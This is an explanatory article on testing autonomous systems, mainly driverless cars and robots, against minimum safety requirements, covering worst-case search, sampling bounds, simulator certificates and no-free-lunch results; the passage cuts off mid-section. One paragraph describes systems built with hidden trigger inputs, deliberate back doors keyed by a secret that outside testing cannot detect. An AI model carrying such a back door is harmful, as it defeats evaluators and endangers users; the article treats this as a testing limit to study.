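# Testing autonomous systems against minimum requirements when the tester chooses the hardest cases

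## Typical conditions, worst conditions and the meaning of a minimum

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, collision-avoidance computers in aircraft, warehouse robots, game-playing programs and software agents built on language models. Makers test these systems before putting them into service, and where a failure can hurt people, public authorities often want tests too. Testers can take situations as they come in ordinary use, so that common ones appear often and strange ones almost never, or they can pick the situations most likely to make the system fail.

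These methods support different statements. Testing in ordinary situations yields an average or a rate, such as crashes per million miles. Testing in deliberately chosen situations helps assess a minimum, a level of performance the system should never fall below in any situation within agreed limits. The difference matters to people on the road because a rate describes a fleet over a year, while a minimum applies to every encounter. Driverless cars have made this a practical matter. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Waymo alone had opened its robotaxis to the public in ten American cities.

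### A car cuts in

Suppose an automated car is keeping to its lane on a main road when a slower car in the next lane moves into the space ahead, so the automated car has to brake. The automated car, or sometimes only its driving software, is the *system under test*. A *scenario* is one complete test situation, including the starting conditions and everything that the other actors and the environment do. Two numbers describe a simple cut-in like this well enough. The relative speed, $v$, is how much faster the automated car is going than the car cutting in. The time gap, $\tau$, is the time the automated car would take to cover the distance to the other car's rear bumper at its present speed. A scenario is then a pair, $s = (v, \tau)$.

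Test designers use this pair or a similar one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, modelled the cut-in by relative speed and distance because a tester cannot set the speed of somebody else's car.

Let the *requirement* be that the automated car always stays at least one metre clear of the car ahead. The *margin*, $h(s)$, measures how well the car met the requirement in scenario $s$, with a value below zero meaning failure. Here it is the smallest gap between the two cars, in metres, minus one. Many tests record only whether there was a crash, so a car that clears the other by ten centimetres gets the same mark as one that clears it by ten metres. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this kind of margin "robustness" in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*.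 A small positive value means that the system came close to breaking its requirement, and a negative value indicates how badly it did so.

Suppose the automated car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), reacts after half a second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared until it has matched the other car's speed. If the other car holds its speed, the margin in metres is

$$h(v,\tau) = 20\tau - 0.5v - \frac{v^2}{12} - 1.$$

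The terms are the starting distance, the distance lost while reacting, the distance lost while braking, and the required metre. With a closing speed of 5 metres per second and a gap of one second, the car has a margin of 14.4 metres. At 10 metres per second and 0.8 seconds, the margin is 1.7 metres. At 10 metres per second and 0.6 seconds, it is −2.3 metres, and the cars collide.

Which of these scenarios a tester may use depends partly on the *operational design domain*, or ODD, the conditions for which the maker designed the system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, lists restrictions of environment, geography and time of day among them. In the Part II tests, the ODD was American city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight, under sun or cloud. This leaves much unrestricted,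 including how abruptly another driver may change lanes. A tester therefore also needs an *admissible set*, $S$, which contains every scenario the tester may choose. For the cut-in, $S$ could contain all combinations of closing speeds up to 10 metres per second and time gaps from 0.8 to 3 seconds.

The last ingredient is the *natural distribution*, $P(s)$, which describes how often each scenario occurs in real use. Researchers estimate it from recordings of traffic. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public driving data set, and *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) drew on 414,770 cut-ins from a large trial at the University of Michigan.

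### Three quantities

With these pieces it is possible to write down three different measures of the same car. The average margin weights every scenario by how often it occurs:

$$\bar{h} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[h(s)].$$

The failure rate is the probability that an encounter drawn from natural traffic ends in failure:

$$F = \Pr_{s \sim P}\,[h(s) < 0].$$

And the *true minimum* is the lowest margin anywhere in the admissible set:

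$$m^{*} = \min_{s \in S} h(s).$$

The formulas for the average and the rate include the natural distribution, but the formula for the minimum does not, so a scenario that occurs once in a century counts as much towards the minimum as one that occurs every morning. The minimum does depend on the admissible set $S$. If the set for the braking car is widened to include time gaps of 0.6 seconds, the car's true minimum drops from 1.7 metres to −2.3 metres, even though the car hasn't changed. If the set is widened far enough, no car could pass. Where to limit the set is disputed. Liu and colleagues sort cut-ins by comparing the braking they demand with what human drivers did in recorded cut-ins, and draw no tests from an "infeasible" class that lies beyond anything observed in humans.

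The idealised car's minimum margin is easy to find. The margin shrinks steadily as the closing speed rises and the gap narrows, so the worst scenario combines the highest admissible closing speed with the smallest admissible gap, and a single test of that scenario shows whether the car meets the requirement. Real driving software is less regular, so testers usually have to search for its failures.

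Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. In a small roundabout, another vehicle edged slightly into the automated car's path. The software began to plan a new path around it, but an error left the car stuck. The fault appeared only when the two cars were in one particular, subtle position relative to each other, and most merging vehicles did not trigger it. A tester who tried only the fastest and closest merges could easily have missed it.

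### Three bad cells in ten thousand

Suppose we divide the cut-in scenarios into a grid of 10,000 equal cells, with 100 steps of relative speed and 100 steps of time gap. The car fails in three cells, which together account for one in a million natural cut-ins, and passes in the rest. It has 8 metres to spare on average where it passes and falls 2 metres short where it fails.

Suppose a car stays 8 metres beyond its required distance in all but one in a million cases, and falls 2 metres short in the remaining one. Its average margin is 8 metres, less a hundredth of a millimetre, and its failure rate is one in a million. Its minimum margin is −2 metres, so a promise that the car would always keep the required distance would be false.

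Would a test have exposed it? Draw 100,000 cut-ins at random from natural traffic. The chance that at least one of them lands in a bad cell is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 10%. Nine times out of ten, a campaign of 100,000 encounters ends with a spotless record. A tester who may choose needs to find only one bad cell, and there are at most 10,000 places to look. Going through the cells in random order without repeating any, that tester will hit a bad one after about 2,500 tests on average, if one test is enough to expose a cell. Natural traffic takes a million encounters on average. The factor of 400 comes merely from ignoring how common each cell is, before the tester has had a single clever idea.

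A clever search method helps only as far as it uses some knowledge of the system. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* that if a tester knows nothing about the system, so that every possible behaviour is equally likely, no order of searching the same set of test cases beats any other on average. Testers do know something about real cars, such as that short gaps are more dangerous than long ones, so the theorem does not rule out good search methods for them. It does mean that a method's success on one car is weak evidence about its success on a very different one.

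A failure rate of one in a million matters differently to different people. If a fleet of 10,000 cars meets 20 cut-ins per car per day, it will have a failure about every five days. An insurer can price that risk, and a health ministry can compare it with the record of human drivers. A negative minimum, which shows only that the system fails in some case, is of little use to either, because every human driver has one too. But for a driver whose manoeuvre falls in a bad cell, failure is close to certain, and it will remain so for anyone who repeats the manoeuvre until somebody fixes the software. EU approval rules, quoted and explained in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), therefore require both an overall target and a demonstration for each safety-relevant scenario.

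The example assumes the rate is known, but in practice it is also hard to measure. If a region makes up one in a million natural cut-ins, the expected number of events in it is 0.01 for the smaller collection mentioned above (11,701 events) and 0.4 for the larger (414,770). Recordings of that size cannot show directly whether the true frequency is one in a million or one in ten million, so the tester has to estimate it with a model of traffic. The minimum does not depend on this frequency, although the tester still has to decide which cases are admissible.

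A system can also pass a test made up of the hardest cases and still perform badly in typical conditions. Autoware.Universe had no collisions in the cut-in test of Liu and colleagues, which ran each of 36 chosen cases three times. But it failed eight of the other thirteen tests, and left-turning vehicles collided with it in more than half of the runs involving them. In randomised simulated traffic, its estimated crash rate was about three per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times that of human drivers.

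### Finding a failure and not finding one

After $n$ tests, a tester holds an *observed minimum*, the lowest margin so far:

$$\hat{m}_n = \min\{h(s_1), \dots, h(s_n)\} \;\ge\; m^{*}.$$

The inequality holds because every tested scenario belongs to the admissible set, so the lowest margin in the whole set cannot be higher than the lowest margin tested. Failures are therefore more conclusive than passes. Suppose a maker claims that the true minimum is at least zero. One admissible scenario with a negative margin refutes the claim, whether the tester found it by guessing, random sampling or months of computation. If all $n$ tested margins are positive, the claim has not been refuted, but the true minimum may still be below zero in a scenario that nobody ran.

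*Falsification* is the usual name for the search for a scenario in which a system breaks a requirement. Corso and colleagues point out that it works only for requirements that forbid a bad event, such as "never closer than one metre", which a recording of one encounter can show that the car broke. It doesn't work for "the car eventually reaches its destination", because a car stuck in a roundabout when the recording ends might yet move off. Adding a time limit makes such a requirement falsifiable, which is one reason test requirements so often contain one.

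A refutation can also be mistaken. The scenario may lie outside the admissible set, or the simulator, not the car, may have caused the failure. But either dispute concerns one concrete event, which someone can replay and perhaps reproduce on a track.

A search that finds no failure is much harder to evaluate. In the grid example, a tester who checks 5,000 different cells at random has an 87.5% chance of hitting at least one of the three bad ones. With only one bad cell the chance would be 50%, and the tester does not know how many there are. Corso and colleagues write that confidence grows with further sampling, and that testers deem a system safe when no failure turns up after "adequate exploration". The difficulty is deciding how much exploration is adequate. To estimate the true minimum from the observed one, a tester needs assumptions about how the margin behaves between the tested points,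 or about how the tester drew them.

Even the result for a single cell can mislead, because software built on learned components may respond differently to the same situation on different runs. Liu and colleagues therefore ran each case three times and counted it as failed if any run ended in a collision. This rule is sensible but can easily miss occasional failures, since a case that goes wrong in one run out of ten will pass three runs 73% of the time. Strictly, the description of the scenario should include whatever varies between runs (timing, sensor noise), which makes the admissible set far larger than a grid of two parameters.

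Clean test results can also become outdated when the software changes. The Autoware developers repaired the roundabout fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. Weng and colleagues treat each version of a robot's software as a different system, so by that standard the repaired car has no test record. In practice, engineers still rely on old results when they have reason to think a change affects only part of the software. Tests of the earlier version cannot show how far the change reaches, so engineers have to judge that themselves.

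### What the tester is able to do

"Worst case" has no meaning until we specify what the tester controls. The weakest tester sets a few parameters before the test and changes nothing once it starts. In Liu and colleagues' cut-in test, for example, the other car holds a constant speed and follows a set curve into the lane, so two starting values determine everything it does.

A stronger tester drives the other car during the test and can brake just as the automated car starts to pull out around it. A tester or opponent who changes the next move after seeing how the system behaves is an *adaptive adversary*. If the other driver makes ten decisions during the encounter, with five options each time, there are nearly ten million possible continuations from every starting cell. If the automated car always does the same thing in the same situation, a fixed script could produce any failure that an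 adaptive adversary could, and reacting only helps the tester find it sooner. Reacting helps more when the car's behaviour varies from run to run, because no script written beforehand fits every run.

Other testers target the sensors. They use spray, dirt on a lens, a low sun or a deliberately misleading sign to make the car misperceive its surroundings, so that it responds correctly to what it perceives but wrongly to what is there. The European Commission includes heavy rain and low sunlight glaring into cameras in its definition of a critical scenario. The Autoware tests could not reveal failures of this kind, because Liu and colleagues bypassed the perception software and fed the true positions of all objects straight into the planner. The 108 clean cut-ins are therefore evidence about the car's decisions when it knows exactly where every object is.

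Each of these extra powers adds scenarios to the admissible set, which can lower the true minimum but never raise it. Reading the software changes neither the scenarios nor the true minimum, but it helps the tester know where to look, so the observed minimum may reach the true one sooner. Sometimes such a tester can also prove a *certified lower bound*, a number that is definitely at or below the true minimum, which outside testing alone cannot establish. Most testers lack this access. They work on a "black box", which *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes as a system they can interact with only by passing inputs in and observing what comes out. Corso and colleagues note that large neural networks are generally too big for the proof methods that work on small ones, so even a tester with all the code may have to test from the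 outside.

A car that passes a harder test can be assumed to pass an easier one only if the harder test contains every scenario of the easier one. Weng and colleagues warn that the usual signs of severity, such as high speeds or strong accelerations, do not justify this assumption, because a robot that passes the seemingly more aggressive test is not always safe in the gentler one. For example, an emergency brake tuned to a leading car that stops hard might respond late to one that slows gradually.

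### Why authorities and developers choose their cases

The simplest reason to choose the hardest cases is that random testing is inefficient when failures are rare. Almost all the tests can end up on safe cases, as DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes from an assurance company's point of view. Liu and colleagues estimate that meaningfully evaluating driverless cars takes billions of miles, too many even for simulation.

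An engineer can usually say where a hand-written braking rule is weakest, but has no such list for a neural network trained on examples. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, observe that learned controllers often go uncertified and can make a system behave unpredictably or unsafely. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand, and they conclude that tests should not concentrate on extreme cases. However, most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so most crashes would happen there even if extreme conditions were far riskier per mile. The figure is still a reason not to test only the scenarios that look frightening to a human driver, since the worst scenario for a particular piece of software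 may look ordinary.

If an authority always runs the same fifty cells of the grid, a maker who knows the test can get those fifty right and never discover the three bad ones, whether or not it intends to cheat. Liu and colleagues randomise the surrounding traffic on every lap partly to make such gaming harder. Under the European legal text that Ciuffo and colleagues reproduce, the approval authority defines the combinations of speed, target position and lane curvature to test, but the pass criteria cover all safety-relevant combinations that may occur in the approved operating conditions, including untested ones.

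## What a finite number of tests can establish

Finding the true minimum means minimising $h(s)$ over every scenario in the admissible set $S$. The minimum observed in testing can be higher than the true minimum but never lower, whereas a maker who wants to promise a minimum needs a number that is no higher than the true one.

To get such a number from test results, the tester has to add an assumption that links untested scenarios to tested ones. The tester might assume that the margin changes only gradually between neighbouring scenarios, that the tests are a random sample of the scenarios the system will face, or that a simulator matches the real machine to within a known error. (Engineers with an exact model of the system can sometimes prove a bound from the model instead.) These assumptions support quite different guarantees.

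### Margins that change gradually

Suppose the margin changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two scenarios:

$$|h(s) - h(s')| \le L \, d(s, s').$$

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous. Suppose also that every admissible scenario lies within distance $r$ of a tested one. Then the worst scenario has a tested neighbour within $r$, and its margin can be at most $Lr$ lower than that neighbour's. Since no tested margin is below the observed minimum,

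$$m^{*} \ge \hat{m}_n - Lr.$$

The right-hand side is a certified lower bound, and it covers every scenario in the set, however rare.

This can work well, as the idealised car in the cut-in example shows. Its margin falls by at most 2.17 metres for each extra metre per second of closing speed, and by at most 20 metres for each second taken off the time gap. Suppose the tester divides the admissible set (closing speeds up to 10 metres per second, gaps from 0.8 to 3 seconds) into 220 cells, each spanning 1 metre per second and 0.1 seconds, and tests the centre of each. Every scenario is then within 0.5 metres per second and 0.05 seconds of a tested one, so no untested margin can be more than 2.08 metres below the lowest tested margin. That margin is 3.73 metres, which gives a certified lower bound of 1.65 metres. The true minimum is 1.67 metres.

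The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Testing every combination of ten values on each of eight parameters requires $10^8$, or 100 million, tests. At one simulated test per second, they would take more than three years. Halving the spacing between values would multiply the number of tests by 256.

A tester can save some of this effort by spacing the tests unevenly. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second and a gap of one second, the car has 14.4 metres to spare, so at that speed no gap longer than 0.72 seconds less can cause a failure. One comfortable pass clears a wide neighbourhood. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, worked out how far this saving goes. Translated from maximising to minimising, their result is that the number of tests needed to find the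 minimum and certify it to within an accuracy $a$ is nearly proportional to

$$\int_S \frac{ds}{(h(s) - m^{*} + a)^{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. Scenarios with margins far above the minimum add almost nothing to the integral. Those close to it add a great deal, and because $d$ is an exponent, even the best possible method can become unaffordable when there are many parameters.

Establishing $L$ is a harder problem. If two scenarios one unit apart have margins that differ by 3 metres, then $L$ is at least 3, but no number of such comparisons can show that it isn't 30. Tests can underestimate $L$, just as they can overestimate the minimum margin, so the figure has to come from physics or from the code. For some machines no such figure exists. *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) describes the response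 of walking robots as non-Lipschitz. Driving software can behave similarly wherever a small change in the situation switches its decision from braking to going ahead.

Engineers often assume that a system that passes a hard case will pass the easier ones. If that were true, a few tests at the limit of what the car can manage would be enough to cover all the easier cases. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on eight open autopilots in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They call one case harder than another if it leaves fewer safe ways to drive and every manoeuvre that works in it also works in the easier case. For a car merging into a main road, they computed the hardest case in which it could still safely go first. The oncoming vehicle travels at the speed limit and is just far enough away, and a stationary vehicle beyond the merge leaves just enough room to stop.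 Moving either vehicle further away can only make the case easier.

Five of the eight autopilots nevertheless had what Li and colleagues call irrational safety failures in at least one of four types of situation. Where these failures occurred, they affected between 1.7% and 7.3% of the test cases. One of the five, Apollo, was also irrationally cautious in 12.7% of merging cases. These percentages are small, but a minimum requirement allows no exceptions, so passing a test at the limit could not replace testing these autopilots on easier cases.

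### Random draws

Random sampling requires independent draws from a fixed distribution. It requires no assumption about how the margin behaves between tests, and the number of parameters doesn't matter.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of draws in which the system would fail. A single draw passes with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $n$ independent draws all pass with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A tester who will accept a chance $\beta$ of being fooled by a lucky streak therefore needs

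$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \beta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.05$ this gives 2,994.2, so 2,995 tests without a failure support the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that under 0.1% of draws fail. The 95% is a property of the testing procedure. If 0.1% or more of draws did fail, all 2,995 tests would pass at most 5% of the time.

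The same argument works for any level of performance. Mandrioli and Maggio (2020), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, used it for programs that reorganise themselves while running, such as a telecare service that switches between providers when some of them fail. They ran up to 500 randomised tests, took the worst result, and applied the formula to the chance that a future run would be worse. The tester doesn't have to know the distribution of results, because the formula holds for any distribution.

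This bound applies to the probability of failure under the sampling distribution, which is very different from the minimum margin. The car's three bad cells out of 10,000 together account for one in a million natural cut-ins, so 99.7% of campaigns of 2,995 draws from natural traffic would be clean. The resulting statement, that under 0.1% of cut-ins fail, would be true, but the car's minimum margin would still be −2 metres. The 0.1% limit is also lenient, since a fleet that meets 200,000 cut-ins a day could have up to 200 failures a day without contradicting it. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean draws.

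The tester could instead draw from the 10,000 cells with equal probability. The three bad cells would then make up 0.03% of the draws on average, and about 41% of campaigns with 2,995 draws would miss all of them. Being 95% confident that under 0.03% of the cells fail takes 9,985 draws, and one or two cells could still be bad. Testing every cell once takes 10,000 tests and misses no bad cells, provided that one test is enough to show whether a cell fails. Random sampling is useful when the set is too large to enumerate and a small failing fraction is tolerable, but it is of little use for establishing a strict minimum.

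Mandrioli and Maggio argue that the true worst case is often uninteresting. For example, a web service has an infinite response time when all its servers are down. This is a good reason to exclude total outages from the admissible set, but a weaker reason to give up on establishing the minimum over the remaining cases, especially where a failure can kill somebody.

The word "minimum" also turns up in guarantees about averages. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a method for evaluating control policies that learned by trial and error, offers a "minimum performance guarantee" that is a lower confidence bound on the average score. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent scores can stray from the true average. For scores between 0 and 1, at 95% confidence, the two-sided version allows a deviation of

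$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}},$$

or about 0.043 after 1,000 tests. A robot that succeeds completely in 98% of runs and fails completely in the others would earn a guaranteed "minimum" of about 0.94. Its lowest score is zero. Other certificates stack several probabilities on top of one another. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, a theoretical paper from 2025, derives a guarantee with three layers: with high confidence in the sample, for most states, under most disturbances, a safety condition holds over the next step. Each "most" leaves out cases that a worst-case tester would go looking for.

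Independent draws are also hard to arrange. In the robot trials of *RoboChallenge* (2025), people set out the objects before each run, and the measured success rate could range from 0% to 100% with the same task, props and model. One tester learned which box positions suited the robot and kept using them, which made the robot look better than it was. To prevent this, the organisers had testers adjust the scene until the camera picture matched a reference image.

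Restarting the count after a failure similarly undermines the result, unless the system has been repaired. If a system fails in exactly 0.1% of draws, a tester who starts again after every failure will eventually get an unbroken run of 2,995 passes to report, after about 19,000 tests on average, even though the system has not improved.

Two honest testers may also get different results from the same test. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, repeatedly ran an accelerated traffic test, with its original code, on the same driving system. Pairs of runs gave markedly different risk estimates, even though each run continued to the same stated precision. This makes it hard for an authority to decide whether to pass a vehicle near the threshold. The paper proposes a modification that gives up some accuracy so that different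 testers can reproduce the results.

### A simulator and a measured gap

Simulated tests are easy enough to run that a thorough search is practical, but the minimum it finds is established only for the simulator. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (Akella, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to extend that result to the real machine.

They begin with a requirement of the form "never leave the safe region" or "reach the target region by a deadline", and a margin that changes by at most $L$ for each unit by which the machine's path changes. They then compare real runs with simulated ones. The simulator counts as accurate to within a gap $g$ if, in every admissible environment, the real path stays within $g$ of the simulated path throughout the test with probability at least $1-\lambda$. Finally they search the simulator for the lowest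 margin over all environments, $h^{*}_{\text{sim}}$. If

$$h^{*}_{\text{sim}} \ge Lg,$$

the real machine meets its requirement with probability at least $1-\lambda$ in any admissible environment. The reasoning is short. Whatever the environment, the simulated margin is at least $h^{*}_{\text{sim}}$. With probability at least $1-\lambda$ the real path differs from the simulated one by no more than $g$, which costs at most $Lg$ of margin, so what is left is zero or more.

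Akella and colleagues tried this on a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that must balance as it drives. The requirement was that it tilt less than 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) throughout a ten-second run, so the margin was 0.7 minus the largest tilt. The tester chose two goal squares on a five-by-five grid and when the Segway had to turn from one to the other. To find the worst combination, they used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the most promising next test. The search ran for 300 simulated tests and settled after about 125 on a minimum margin of 0.225 radians, which occurred when the goal changed after 4.885 seconds.

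To measure the gap between simulation and reality, they compared 300 pairs of real and simulated runs. In 95% of the pairs, the largest deviation was no more than 0.125. Because $L$ is 1 and 0.225 exceeds 0.125, they concluded that the Segway stays upright with probability at least 95% for any choice of goals and switching time. Seven real runs of the worst combination all stayed within the limit.

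The theorem holds for each environment, but the experiment does not fully establish its premises. The search method provably converges in expectation, but this gives no definite bound on its error after 300 tests. Akella and colleagues state that they assume 0.225 is the true minimum in the simulator, so they use an observed minimum where the theorem requires a lower bound. Their estimate of the gap is also weaker than the theorem requires, because the simulator must be accurate in every environment, including the worst one, and the experiment pools all 300 pairs into a single distribution. The 95% figure is estimated directly from the sample, with no allowance for chance. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of such deviations fall below the limit, one would have to set the limit at the ninth-largest of the 300 rather than roughly the sixteenth-largest.

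The published formula for the deviation also contains an error, because it gives a weighted sum of squares without taking the square root. If the 0.125 is a squared angle, the tilt could differ by up to 0.35 radians and the condition fails. If the experimenters took the root but left it out of the text, the numbers are unaffected. The seven real runs cannot resolve this, because seven runs without a failure show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 35%.

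Even if every assumption holds, the method guarantees only a 95% probability of success, so the Segway could still fall in one run out of twenty. To reach 99.9% with this method, the tester would need thousands of paired runs to measure the gap between the simulator and the real system, and the simulator would then save little real testing.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, certify a robot's true average score without having to trust the simulator. Their method tests each possible value of that average by betting against it. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each real trial, stakes some of it on the result being above or below the value. If the value is correct, the gambler's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can rule out any value for which it does. Simulators only help decide how much to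 stake, so a bad one leads to poor bets and a wide range of remaining values but cannot make the certificate invalid. The tester may also stop at any time. In the experiments, the method narrowed the certified range by about half compared with other methods, and by about a third when there were 30 or fewer real trials. But the certificate covers only the average, and a statement about the minimum has no comparable protection, because a simulator that lacks the fatal scenario can completely mislead the tester.

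### When the tester knows nothing about the system

None of these methods specifies which scenario to test next. Weng and colleagues proved that no order of testing beats another when the tester knows nothing about the system. This result challenges the common belief among testers that testing high speeds, short gaps and hard pushes finds failures sooner, but it depends on an unusually strict meaning of "black box".

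The theorem assumes that the numbers of states and test actions are finite, which is reasonable for digital equipment, and that the tester never repeats a run. A system is a rule that assigns a next state to every combination of state and action. The paper defines a black box as a system about which the tester knows so little that every such rule is equally likely. The theorem compares two "Type I" algorithms, which choose from the same states and actions but in a different order or with different probabilities. Summed over all possible systems, the probability of obtaining any particular sequence of test results after $m$ runs is the same for both algorithms.

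A grid with three cells shows why. If each cell can be a pass or a fail, there are eight possible systems. Whichever cell the tester tries first, four of the eight fail there. Of the four that pass, two fail in the next cell tried, and of the remaining two, one fails in the last. The order makes no difference because a result in one cell gives no information about the others. The general proof works the same way, one test at a time. After any set of results, the systems still possible are divided evenly among the outcomes of the next test. The final step groups all the outcomes that count as the same safety result.

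The even spread is exact when each run is one step. In longer runs, two tests can pass through the same state, in which case the earlier test partly predicts the later one. A tester who avoids states already visited therefore gains a slight advantage, even in a world without structure. The published proof does not account for this advantage, but shared states are rare when there are very many states, so the correction would be small.

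Weng and colleagues illustrate the theorem with Cassie, a two-legged robot, in a simulator. The robot had to keep walking at 0.4 metres per second for ten seconds while the tester pushed its torso every other second, with up to 40 newtons forwards or backwards and 20 newtons sideways. They tested two of the best available controllers. One, a neural network, was especially vulnerable to pushes from behind on the left. The other was most vulnerable in a different direction, so an order of tests that quickly exposed one controller's weakness was slow to expose the other's. Stronger pushes weren't always harder to withstand. In one condition the neural network withstood a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell over at 10.

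The experiment does not show that all attacks are equally good against the systems people actually build. It assumes that every system is equally likely, which is very hard to defend as a description of those systems. If pass and fail were equally likely in each of 10,000 cells, a typical car would fail in about 5,000 of them, and any tester would find a failure within about two tests, so nobody would need a search method. Cars that fail in only three cells would be so rare that no tester would ever meet one.

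The order of testing also makes no difference under a weaker assumption than the theorem's, that the car has exactly three bad cells and every placement of them is equally likely. Both results depend on failures being equally likely anywhere, and there is good reason to think they aren't in real machines. A tester might suspect that the bad cells are among the 100 that combine the highest speeds with the shortest gaps. If the suspicion is right, trying those first finds a failure after about 25 tests on average, compared with 2,500 for a blind search. If it is wrong, the tester has wasted 100 tests. Almost any physical knowledge that supports the suspicion is therefore enough reason to test those cells first.

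Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, takes a similar view of the original theorems, which concern search and learning in general. He argues that they are important for analyzing cases where some problems are more likely than others, and as a warning against calling an algorithm strong without stating which problems it will face. Weng and colleagues concede that their theorem does not hold for the complete set of situations in their vehicle experiments, because a car cannot accelerate arbitrarily or slide sideways, and it normally stays still once it has braked to a stop. They suggest that the black-box assumption may still hold within parts of the set.

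Somebody can deliberately hide a failure in inputs that tests rarely reach. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies systems that behave safely except on a set of trigger inputs, which are rare in testing but may be common in use. For example, a car may be tested on data that contain little snow, then sold to a buyer in a snowy region. Suppose snow makes up one in 10,000 test draws, and one car always fails in snow while another never does. After 1,000 random tests, any method of estimating this buyer's risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, must be off by at least 0.23 on average for one of the two cars.

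If the trigger is snow, a tester who can choose inputs will simply test in snow. Srivastava therefore also considers triggers scattered by a mathematical function that makes them look random, so that each new input has the same small chance of being a trigger whatever the earlier answers were. If one input in 10,000 is a trigger, even 1,000 cleverly chosen queries have at most a 10% chance of hitting one. Srivastava points out that missing the triggers makes little difference to the estimated risk if they are just as rare in use. They become dangerous when somebody holds a secret key that produces them at will. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no tester with realistic computing power and without the key could then tell the dangerous system from a safe one. Accidental faults in a braking program don't behave like this, but deliberate back doors might, and more testing from outside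 is a poor defence against them.

### Which of two testers is harsher

Weng and colleagues use the term "Type II differences" for differences in what testers can do, not just in the order in which they do it. The theorem does not apply to these differences. Comparing such testers requires a definition of aggressiveness, and the obvious measure, the share of runs that end in failure, is unreliable.

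They propose to compare testers by the sets of starting states from which the system is safe. A set is *almost safe* against a given tester if it contains no failure states and at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting states lead to runs that leave the set. The sample-size formula gives the number of clean runs needed to support the claim that a set is almost safe. One tester is more aggressive than another if its almost safe set lies strictly inside the other's. Passing the more aggressive tester's test then implies passing the other's, apart from the small fraction of starting states.

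To check a suspected ranking of two testers, one maps the safe set for the supposedly harsher tester and then starts the other tester's runs from inside it. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and a 0.01% chance of error, 917 clean runs are enough if they also stay almost entirely within the set. On the walking robot, mapping the other tester's safe set from scratch took 3,061 runs.

In the vehicle experiment, two simulated driving programs followed a lead car on a three-lane road. One could only brake, and the other could also change lanes. The lead car behaved in five ways, each for 1,000 runs with random starting conditions.

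| Behaviour of the lead car | Failure rate, program that only brakes | Failure rate, program that can change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane and speed | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Brakes to a stop in its lane | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Cuts in from the next lane, then brakes to a stop | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| Predicts the other car's path and moves into it | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Follows a neural network trained to cause rear-end collisions | 41.0% | 40.7% |

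The neural network caused by far the highest failure rate, but it was not the harder test from every starting state. For the program that can change lanes, 31.5% of all starting states were safe against the cut-in and unsafe against the network, but 7% were the other way round. In one of that 7%, the lead car started ten metres ahead in the next lane, travelling 15 metres per second faster. The network changed lanes and braked so early that the following car could stop. The simpler cut-in routine stayed alongside for longer, moved over at a worse moment and caused a collision.

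The safe sets also have limits. To keep the computation manageable, Weng and colleagues grouped together states up to five metres and five metres per second apart, which assumes that the outcome changes little between such states. The walking robot lacked this gradual change, and an autopilot's decisions may lack it too. But the recorded collision does not depend on this assumption, and an authority that kept only the neural network because of its failure rate would have missed the collision.

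## Proofs that cover every case in a model

If engineers can write equations for the system under test and for everything that may act on it, they can derive a certified lower bound from them instead of sampling scenarios. Such a proof covers every admissible scenario, however rare. However, the equations must be right, and someone has to decide which behaviors of the system's surroundings are admissible.

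### A game between controller and disturbance

*Reachability analysis* treats an encounter as a game. Let $x$ be the state of the encounter, such as the positions and speeds of two cars. At every moment the controller chooses an input $u$, such as braking or steering. A second player, the *disturbance*, chooses an input $d$, which stands for everything the controller doesn't command, including other drivers and the wind. The controller's aim is a high margin and the disturbance's aim is a low one. If $h(x,u,d)$ is the lowest margin during a run that starts in $x$, the *value function* is

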